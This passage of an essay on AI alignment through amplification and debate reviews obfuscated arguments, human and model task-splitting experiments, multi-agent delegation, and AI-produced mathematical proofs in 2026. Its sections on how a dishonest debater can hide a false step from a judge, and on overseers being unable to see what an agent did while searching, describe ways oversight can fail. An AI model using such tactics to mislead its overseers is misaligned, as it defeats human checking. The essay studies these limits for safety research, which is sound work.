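In his other post, Byrnes rejects iterated amplification but tries to save the idea of acting on approval. In his example, Alex admires a man who values honesty. Alex won't trick the man into thinking Alex is honest, even if he is sure he would get away with it, because he imagines the man's disapproval while still considering the plan. The approval comes from something Alex has learned, not from a tree of overseers. Byrnes hopes an AI might work similarly, but he says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe system.

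### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even workers who understand and check every step can accept a false conclusion. In an *obfuscated argument*, the conclusion is wrong, but each step looks sound and nobody can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. Suppose a number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor.

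Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses one, Alice divides its range into ten and makes the same claim about each smaller range. When only one range contains a factor, Bob has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly each time, so his chance of choosing correctly six times in a row is one in a million. The judge eventually checks a single number, finds that it isn't a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

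Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power. People who approve an AI's work one step at a time face the same problem. They may have good reason to think a plan is wrong and still find nothing to object to.

An earlier remedy required the AI to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. This works, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, that people need to look at only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules instead. Alice, the *prover*, still divides the problem into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, now gives a probability that each claim is true rather than having to find the false one. Alice chooses a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and she gains more the further off he was.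 The debate then moves to that claim, and at the end a person checks a claim directly.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a mistake in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most about 1 point. Bob can also say at the start that Alice's overall conclusion is probably false. Since she can't show where his estimates are wrong, she gains almost nothing from the trick.

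In ordinary work this would change who has to supply the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a computer program. Under the new rules, a reviewer can say that a certain part looks unreliable, instead of having to find the bug as the old rules required, and the AI then has to provide tests that show the part works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that keeps her winnings low and takes a limited multiple of her computing power. But that multiple grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. One factor in it is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time.

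An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims lead to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. But if a proof needs all 40 of its steps to be correct, and each has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the proof fails could be as high as 40%.

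The method rejects a claim, even a true one, if an honest Alice has no stable way to argue for it. Even when she has one, her guaranteed reward can be tiny: an average score of only 1/4,096 in a debate as stable as the drug example, with five levels of claims below the main question. That could be a very weak training signal. The result is purely theoretical so far. The first version of the main theorem had an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

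Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the caution is justified when an argument rests on human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise claims all being exactly right. But long chains of reasoning often have this form, and splitting work into smaller steps tends to make the chains longer.

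## Experiments that split hard tasks into small steps

Amplification can work only if hard intellectual tasks can be split into small pieces, and researchers have tested whether they can. The first experiments gave each volunteer a few minutes on a problem or a few sentences of a text. Later experiments gave the pieces to language models, and in 2025 researchers got a small model to complete more than a million steps in a row without a mistake.

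### Programming in ten-minute turns

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment in which 103 programmers worked in relay from September to November 2018. Goldhaber led it with help from Ought. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle from the website Project Euler, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. One of the easier puzzles was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

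The players started 40 puzzles and solved four in a combined 48 hours of work. The organisers estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough to solve 32. The comparison is rough because nobody timed the players working alone, and many puzzles got very little attention, with only 25 of the 40 having more than five players.

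The longest chain had 41 players. One line of their code set a value wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, which wasn't long enough to understand the program and find the bug. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler counts as wrong.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made the most progress when someone earlier had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But few players had time to understand the problem well enough to set such jobs. Some spent their turns tidying the notes so that later players would know what to skip.

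Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players. In the discussion under the post, one of the organisers said that the failures could have come from the choice of puzzles, the players or the software, so the trial provided little evidence on the larger question. It was also an imperfect test of Christiano's tree, because the relay players could all read the original puzzle, while each worker in the tree sees only their own subquestion.

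### Judging an argument from fragments

A later trial came closer to the tree structure. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones when each person saw only a fragment of the argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and argued for it in either case, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

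Each judge saw one step. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, while others saw the main claim and decided whether it would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
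| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges did better than the roughly 51% accuracy they would have had by rejecting every claim, so the fragments gave them some information. But they accepted fewer than half of the true claims. Splitting the argument into subclaims also had no clear advantage over showing quotations for the main claim. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and under another reasonable rule, accuracy for the split arguments fell to 59%.

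Requiring every step to pass makes it harder for an argument to be accepted, even a sound one. The split arguments had about four steps each. If each sound step had an independent 80% chance of passing, only 41% of sound four-step arguments would be accepted.

Ought found that many of the mistakes involved evidence that short quotations could not capture. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review showed that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation did. Some true claims were hard to support with quotations, because a long paragraph could leave no doubt that the reviewer liked a film even though none of its sentences praised it.

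The judges also missed logical gaps. In one argument, four subclaims established that a film made political statements, that China had banned it, and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading anyway. The conclusion was that the reviewer was glad the *political statement* was spreading, but the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

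Better rules might fix some of these problems, and Ought proposed several. But the conditions were fairly favorable to the method. The reviews were about a page long, and the experts, who worked for Ought, were told to choose claims that suited two-level arguments.

### Learning to answer without seeing the answers

Christiano and colleagues wrote programs to split the tasks in their 2018 experiments, so they did not test whether people can do it. Besides applying a rule many times, the tasks included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and adding up entries in a table. One table task might be to add all entries whose six-digit label matches 0??1??, where each question mark can be 0 or 1. The program would replace the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, get both totals from the model, and add them.

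The splitting program could look up the most basic facts, such as a single entry in the table. The model was never given correct answers to the full questions, but it learned nearly as quickly as a model trained directly on them, using about twice as much computation per question. Each task needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

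That difference would matter a great deal if a person had to supply the examples, but the researchers already had a method of splitting that was certain to work. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier splits that people would use.

### Summarising a book from its parts

A few years later, OpenAI tried a real task, summarising whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

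People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries the model wrote. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so they could train the model without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had read a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The test used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, a rating that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones.

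Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes at each level passed into the next. Training the model on every level worked no better than training it only on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them, although it should have helped. Wu and colleagues found training at the higher levels difficult, and their final attempt made the model worse.

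Some mistakes came from splitting up the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry that chapter summaries will miss love or resentment that builds up through small hints, because each hint is too minor to include. The Ebert judges had faced the same difficulty with much shorter texts.

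The project also compared training models to copy human summaries of single passages with training them on people's choices between summaries. Choosing between two summaries took people about a third as long as writing one. A smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 choices did considerably better than one trained to copy 20,000 written summaries. So even when passages were short enough for people to summarize, adding their choices improved the model more than adding more written summaries.

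### Questions about scientific papers

In the book experiment, a fixed algorithm split the text at randomly chosen points. Ought's later work let people design and improve the way a task was split. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a simple system that found the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a language model answer from it. They looked for wrong answers, traced each to the step that caused it, changed that step, and tried again.

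| Task | Simple system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains on papers that the developers had held back for testing, although the second row is based on only 20 trials. For the placebo questions, the developers copied how they read papers themselves. They had noticed that papers usually describe each group of participants, and that one group is usually easy to identify as the placebo group. The system therefore listed the groups, described them and checked whether any received a placebo. Separately, it asked the same question of every paragraph and combined the answers.

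Almost all of the improvement in detecting placebos came from checking every paragraph. The steps modelled on the developers' reasoning about groups contributed very little, because whenever their output included a possible placebo group, it also included a doubt about whether participants could tell which group they were in. A rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well as the full system, scoring 94%, but only 10% of its descriptions of the placebo were right.

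On the question about following the treatment, the simple system's main fault was reading the wrong paragraph. Letting the model read several likely paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing it examples of experts' answers raised it to 70%. But adding a step that discarded irrelevant paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, and adding background information to each paragraph also left it at 54%.

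Reppert and colleagues knew the correct answers while they were improving the system, so they could tell which steps to keep. People working on a question that nobody can answer couldn't check their steps this way. Much of the benefit also came from getting around the model's difficulty with long texts, which newer models handle far better. But Ought argued for splitting tasks because of safety and its use on tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure, not because it raised scores.

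### A million moves without a mistake

Each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. EleutherAI saw this when it tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, in which the answer to one calculation feeds into the next. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it worked step by step, compared with 15% when it answered at once. With three levels, working step by step was still far more accurate than answering at once, but its accuracy dropped to 17%.

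*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to stop errors from building up. The researchers tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models that tried to write out a whole solution did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

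MAKER sent a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The request contained the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes.

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, each vote is right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and the winner needs a lead of 4 votes. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly 4 more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is always (0.99/0.01)⁴ = 99⁴ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

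1 / (1 + 99⁴) ≈ 1 in 96 million.

Over 1,048,575 moves, this gives about a 1.1% chance of at least one mistake. Each one-vote increase in the lead makes a mistake about 99 times less likely.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
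| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 votes | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, reaching a lead of 4 takes an average of only about 4.1 votes per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead about one vote larger.

The calculation also shows why the pieces had to be so small. If a model with 99% accuracy per move had to produce 1,000 moves at a time, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so correct answers would almost never turn up often enough to outvote the others.

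GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, so a lead of 3 was enough. With that lead and an error rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the solution would be about 0.1%. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### When the voters make the same mistake

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same error. In a preliminary test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs never both failed on the same move. But in the full solution, one move took 18 votes to settle. The model kept reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. If it had made this mistake more often than it read the list correctly, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

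Meyerson and colleagues reduced such errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and contradictory. Incorrectly formatted answers tended to show the same confusion.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method because every move has one right answer and two answers match only if they are identical. The Ebert judges disagreed widely about whether a quotation supported a claim, and asking more judges would not have revealed what the fragment left out.

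### Who supplied the method?

Every request in the million-move solution included the solving strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. A person who follows these two rules will solve the puzzle even without understanding why they work. The model's moves were therefore recognisable in the strictest sense, since a person with the same instructions would have made the same moves.

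Meyerson and colleagues did this on purpose, to separate *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insight* (finding one). They note that language models usually suggest this strategy when nobody gives them one, so GPT-4.1 mini might well have found it. The strategy is well known, and a short computer program can carry it out perfectly.

In a smaller experiment, the model had to find the split itself. Some copies of the model proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, each with a rule for combining the results. Other copies voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the process on the simpler problems. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, well above what the model achieved in a single attempt. This is a step towards insight, although many textbooks explain how to break up a multiplication.

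### Teaching models to delegate

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to train models to split tasks themselves. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to hand subtasks to copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn. The subtasks mostly resembled smaller versions of the original task, as in the Towers of Hanoi. They point out that many real tasks need different kinds of subtasks, such as looking something up, writing code and debugging it. They also trained separately for each subject, so it is still unknown whether an agent that learns to delegate in one can do so in another.

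A reward for the final result gives little information about whether a particular delegation was sensible. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) proposes a separate reward for splitting, based on how much of the finished work each delegation covered. If a solved task was ultimately split into 20 smallest pieces and one delegation covered 8 of them, that delegation would score 0.4. Delegating something trivial earns almost nothing, and every delegation scores zero if the whole attempt fails.

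Trial and error doesn't always lead a model to a good way to split a task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) studied how a model can divide a long document among several agents, and found that models have little natural tendency to do this well. The paper reported that reinforcement learning settled on simpler strategies that gave worse results, even when a second model judged the agents' work. The researchers instead trained the model to imitate examples of a good strategy. Worked examples can similarly help a model that would otherwise never earn a reward.

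Delegation can also make answers worse. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared systems in which one model passes questions to others with systems in which the same model uses search tools directly. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions about events after the delegating model's training ended, it could lower accuracy substantially, while direct search worked much better.

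Stojanovska and colleagues found that the first model sometimes distorted the question when passing it on, and that information got lost between the agents. A model without information about a recent election might send its helper a question about the previous winner. The helper could then answer that question correctly and still return the wrong answer to the original one. Christiano's tree depends on good subquestions from the person or model at the top, and these are hardest to write on subjects where that person or model has the least knowledge.

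### More labour, fewer errors or better methods

Most of the gains in these experiments came from doing more work or making fewer errors. Splitting the task let GPT-3 cover books that it could not take in at once, and let people train the model without reading the books. In Ought's work on scientific papers, the largest gain in detecting placebos came from checking every paragraph instead of one. With MAKER, a model that was already right about 999 times in 1,000 made no mistakes in a million moves.

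People supplied the method in nearly all the successful trials. Programmers wrote the splitting rules for Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a fixed procedure divided the books, and Ought's developers designed and repaired the steps for reading papers. The multiplication experiment is the clearest case of a model choosing the split, and the model rediscovered something people already knew how to do.

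No trial showed split-up work outperforming the best unaided expert on a task that the expert had time to do. Several could not have shown this, because they counted experts' answers as correct. The Ebert judges were trying to match someone who had read the review, and the reference answers to the scientific questions came from people who had read the papers. When Wu and colleagues compared the model with people directly, the people did better.

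The million-move solution exceeds what anyone could reliably do by hand. At one move per second, a person would need 12 days without sleep. But an expert with an ordinary computer could have produced it almost immediately, so the achievement is getting a language model to work that reliably.

These results don't rule out the larger gains that Christiano hoped for. The human experiments were tiny compared with the trees he imagined, and the arguments in the Ebert trial had only two levels. Reliable execution would also be very valuable once somebody has found a good way to divide a problem. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

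## What the AI research results of 2026 show about methods

In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that people had failed to settle for decades. There were no proofs for them to copy, so on these questions they went beyond human ability. They may have invented new methods, or applied known methods more widely and for longer than any person has time to. They may also have relied on some check of their results, or taken steps along the way that people could have followed. Most specialists have had only weeks to study the evidence, and it supports different explanations for different results.

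OpenAI released the largest batch on October 6, all of it produced by a model the public could not use. The company sorted 722 papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one agent answering one prompt. A single agent therefore usually had the whole problem, whereas in Christiano's tree thousands of workers would each have seen a small piece of it.

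### A strange code and a borrowed theory

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as Max Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method always finds the best division, but a standard fast method always finds one with at least about 88% as many links between the groups as the best division has. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly higher percentage is as hard as finding the best division.

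Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing out a proposed solution with so much redundancy that checking a few symbols shows whether it is sound. A noise test, for example, compares the symbols at two nearly identical positions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. Her husband and fellow complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" through "some crazy recursive construction". She had evidently expected the long code or the short code, but the proof used neither.

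Her reaction is the strongest testimony from a specialist that one of these systems invented something, but she gave it on the evening of the release, about a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask a model to piece together the paper's claim about its noise test. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. The code is new, but it plays a familiar part in a familiar kind of argument, so people in the field at least know what it is for.

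An earlier result relied more on existing mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane grows barely faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model refuted this by constructing arrangements with about *n*^(1 + ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸. The model used high-powered results from algebraic number theory, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction, raising the exponent to about 1.014. Ignoring constant factors, a million points would give about 1.2 million pairs under Sawin's exponent and almost exactly a million under the model's.

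People could evidently follow this proof, since one of them made it much stronger. The tools already existed, and the model found a way to apply them to a problem that had been open for 80 years.

### An exponent that many experts had guessed wrong

The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ operations. Volker Strassen found a faster way in the late 1960s, and researchers have been lowering the exponent ever since.

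| Method or belief | Exponent | Doubling *n* multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen's method | 2.81 | 7 |
| Best known before OpenAI's result | 2.37 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's method, now proved to be the best possible | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 |

OpenAI published the method with exponent 9/4 in October, and on November 24 it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. The model had to find only one working algorithm for the first result, but for the second it had to rule out a lower exponent for every possible algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving that any exponent above 2 is necessary to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

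He had also often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the true exponent was 2, so the model's answer can't have come from something like a vote among the experts it had read. Another October result solved a quantum computing problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. These results show that a model isn't tied to its demonstrators' opinions. They are weaker evidence that it isn't tied to their techniques, because a proof made entirely of standard steps can overturn a popular guess.

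OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform followed the same course, with a faster method in October and a proof of the limit in November. The Fourier transform rewrites a series of samples as a mixture of frequencies, and it also speeds up the multiplication of long numbers. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, one can multiply every digit of the first number by every digit of the second and add up the products in columns. The column totals are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns them into 7,006,652. Long numbers require a huge number of these small multiplications. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *What AI math is like*, the transform avoids them by converting both strings of digits into a form in which each entry of one needs multiplying by only one entry of the other. Reversing the transform on the products gives the column totals.

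The standard method since the 1960s, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), needs about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI's October method replaced log *N* with log *N* to a power that Aaronson gave as roughly 0.9999999999999, which saves less than one part in a trillion of the operations for a million samples. The November paper proved that the minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. For a million samples, that reduces the factor multiplying *N* from about 20 to about 4.5, leaving out constant factors. The result covers linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values that the circuit already has, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. OpenAI published a machine-checkable version of the proof, and an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked it.

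Buterin describes most of the new algorithms as "galactic", meaning they outperform older ones only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use. People were publishing galactic algorithms long before 2026, so these aren't a sign of an inhuman method. Theorists measure progress by exponents and ignore constant factors, and the model found algorithms that do well by that measure. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he is sure that the papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use once they understood them.

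### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. This implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He published no paper, only code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

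Alpöge led the early work. He combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

The proof is based on one that people already knew. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers, and Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of it. To limit how many points satisfy an equation, he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If each point is a zero of *multiplicity* five, meaning it counts five times, there can be at most 20 points, and a higher multiplicity would lower that limit further.

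Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so nobody knew how to carry the argument over. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in *theta lifts*, an existing tool that turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. They chained many lifts together, and each one acts much like an increase in multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain should be about √*X* lifts long, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

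The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used a known strategy and a known tool on a scale that apparently nobody had considered. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He sorted the steps of five machine-checked proofs, two found by AI systems and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%.

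Zador stresses that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting, based on the names of files and results. The Riemann code was also enormous, and some of the fields it covers may be background that a shorter proof would not need. Still, the map fits what mathematicians kept telling him, that AI proofs range more widely than human ones. According to Zador, Terence Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The proof may well have made such a connection.

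A model that has read the literature of every field can combine results that no single person knows all of. In the small experiment with invented facts, a language model got most of the questions wrong when it had to combine two facts from different experts. The Riemann proof suggests that larger models have become far better at this.

Zador compares Claude's method to the brute-force search that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov. The comparison fits the breadth of the proof but gives little information about how Claude searched. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions using a procedure its programmers wrote. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many approaches Claude tried, or why it proposed a chain of that length. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) instead thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent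 of AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Checking every line without understanding the proof

Players understood Move 37 soon after the game. Mathematicians were certain within days that the Riemann proof was correct, but they are still working to understand it.

Lean contains a small program called a *kernel*, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records the checks that Rubinstein ran on computers at the University of Waterloo. The proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Every file passed, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and results. A kernel can't check whether the five final theorems state what mathematicians mean by the Riemann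 hypothesis and its generalisation, and Rubinstein also explained why they do.

According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the original Lean proof of the five theorems was probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take about 24 working years. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take about five working weeks to read at that speed. So most of the original length wasn't needed to prove the theorems.

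A person could check each of those lines, so each is recognisable in the loosest sense. But checking lines one by one doesn't tell anyone how the proof works. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with help from three AI systems. The draft of November 22 ran to 265 pages, and it still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any outright.

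Mathematicians disagree about how to view this. Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), replied in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, though he later agreed that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit. He thinks the work on the hypothesis can now begin.

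People do sometimes come to understand a proof that AI found. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how experts worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in only part of the region where the full hypothesis forbids them. Tao has argued that mathematicians should now put less weight on being first and more on digesting proofs until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If they succeed with the Riemann hypothesis, the textbook proof may look quite human, and it would be easy to forget that people had not found it.

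Even someone who fully understood the proof would not learn how the search for it went, because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning with 372 groups of results, but a summary does not record every step. An overseer approving an AI's work as it went along would have to judge the search and decide, before anyone knew the outcome, whether a chain of 1,000 theta lifts was worth trying.

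In mathematics the overseer can let the system try ideas freely, since a bad one only wastes computing time and the kernel will reject a false proof. But Yudkowsky's worry about the Rubik's Cube program applies here too, because even a perfect check of the proof doesn't show what else the agent did while producing it.

### Dozens of agents and one proof checker

Two other projects come much closer to the plan of splitting a large task into small pieces. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days with one researcher in charge, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The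 human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished the computer-checked version in 24 days.

The agents in both projects were translating published proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. Such a proof skips whatever an expert reader can fill in, and it relies on earlier papers that do the same. The translator has to define every object exactly, break each argument into small claims, and prove them all.

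This work is easy to divide among agents because a claim in Lean has an exact statement. If one agent needs a lemma about a certain family of groups, it can write down the statement and carry on as if the lemma were proved, while another agent looks for the proof. The kernel then checks the proof against that statement, so the first agent doesn't have to trust the second or follow its reasoning. Any claim that still lacks a proof shows up as a gap. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes the same attraction for human teams, who can solve a problem in chunks and put them together knowing that every piece is correct.

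Without such a check, errors would accumulate, as they did in Ought's programming relay. If each of 15,000 pages had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about three in ten million. A kernel rejects a faulty proof as soon as an agent submits it. It also catches mistakes that every agent makes, which a vote among copies of one model would miss. Axiom's agents also exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor.

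The weak point of this check is the definitions. If an agent defined "simple group" wrongly, the kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. People therefore still have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, but that is far less than 15,000 pages.

These projects are the best evidence so far that many agents can finish an intellectual task too large for any one person to check. The agents were faster and more reliable than people. In both cases, though, they began with a proof that mathematicians had already found and divided into lemmas. The agents had to find many smaller steps themselves, but they didn't have to work out how to break up an unsolved problem. So the main doubt about amplification remains as it was after the experiments on splitting tasks.

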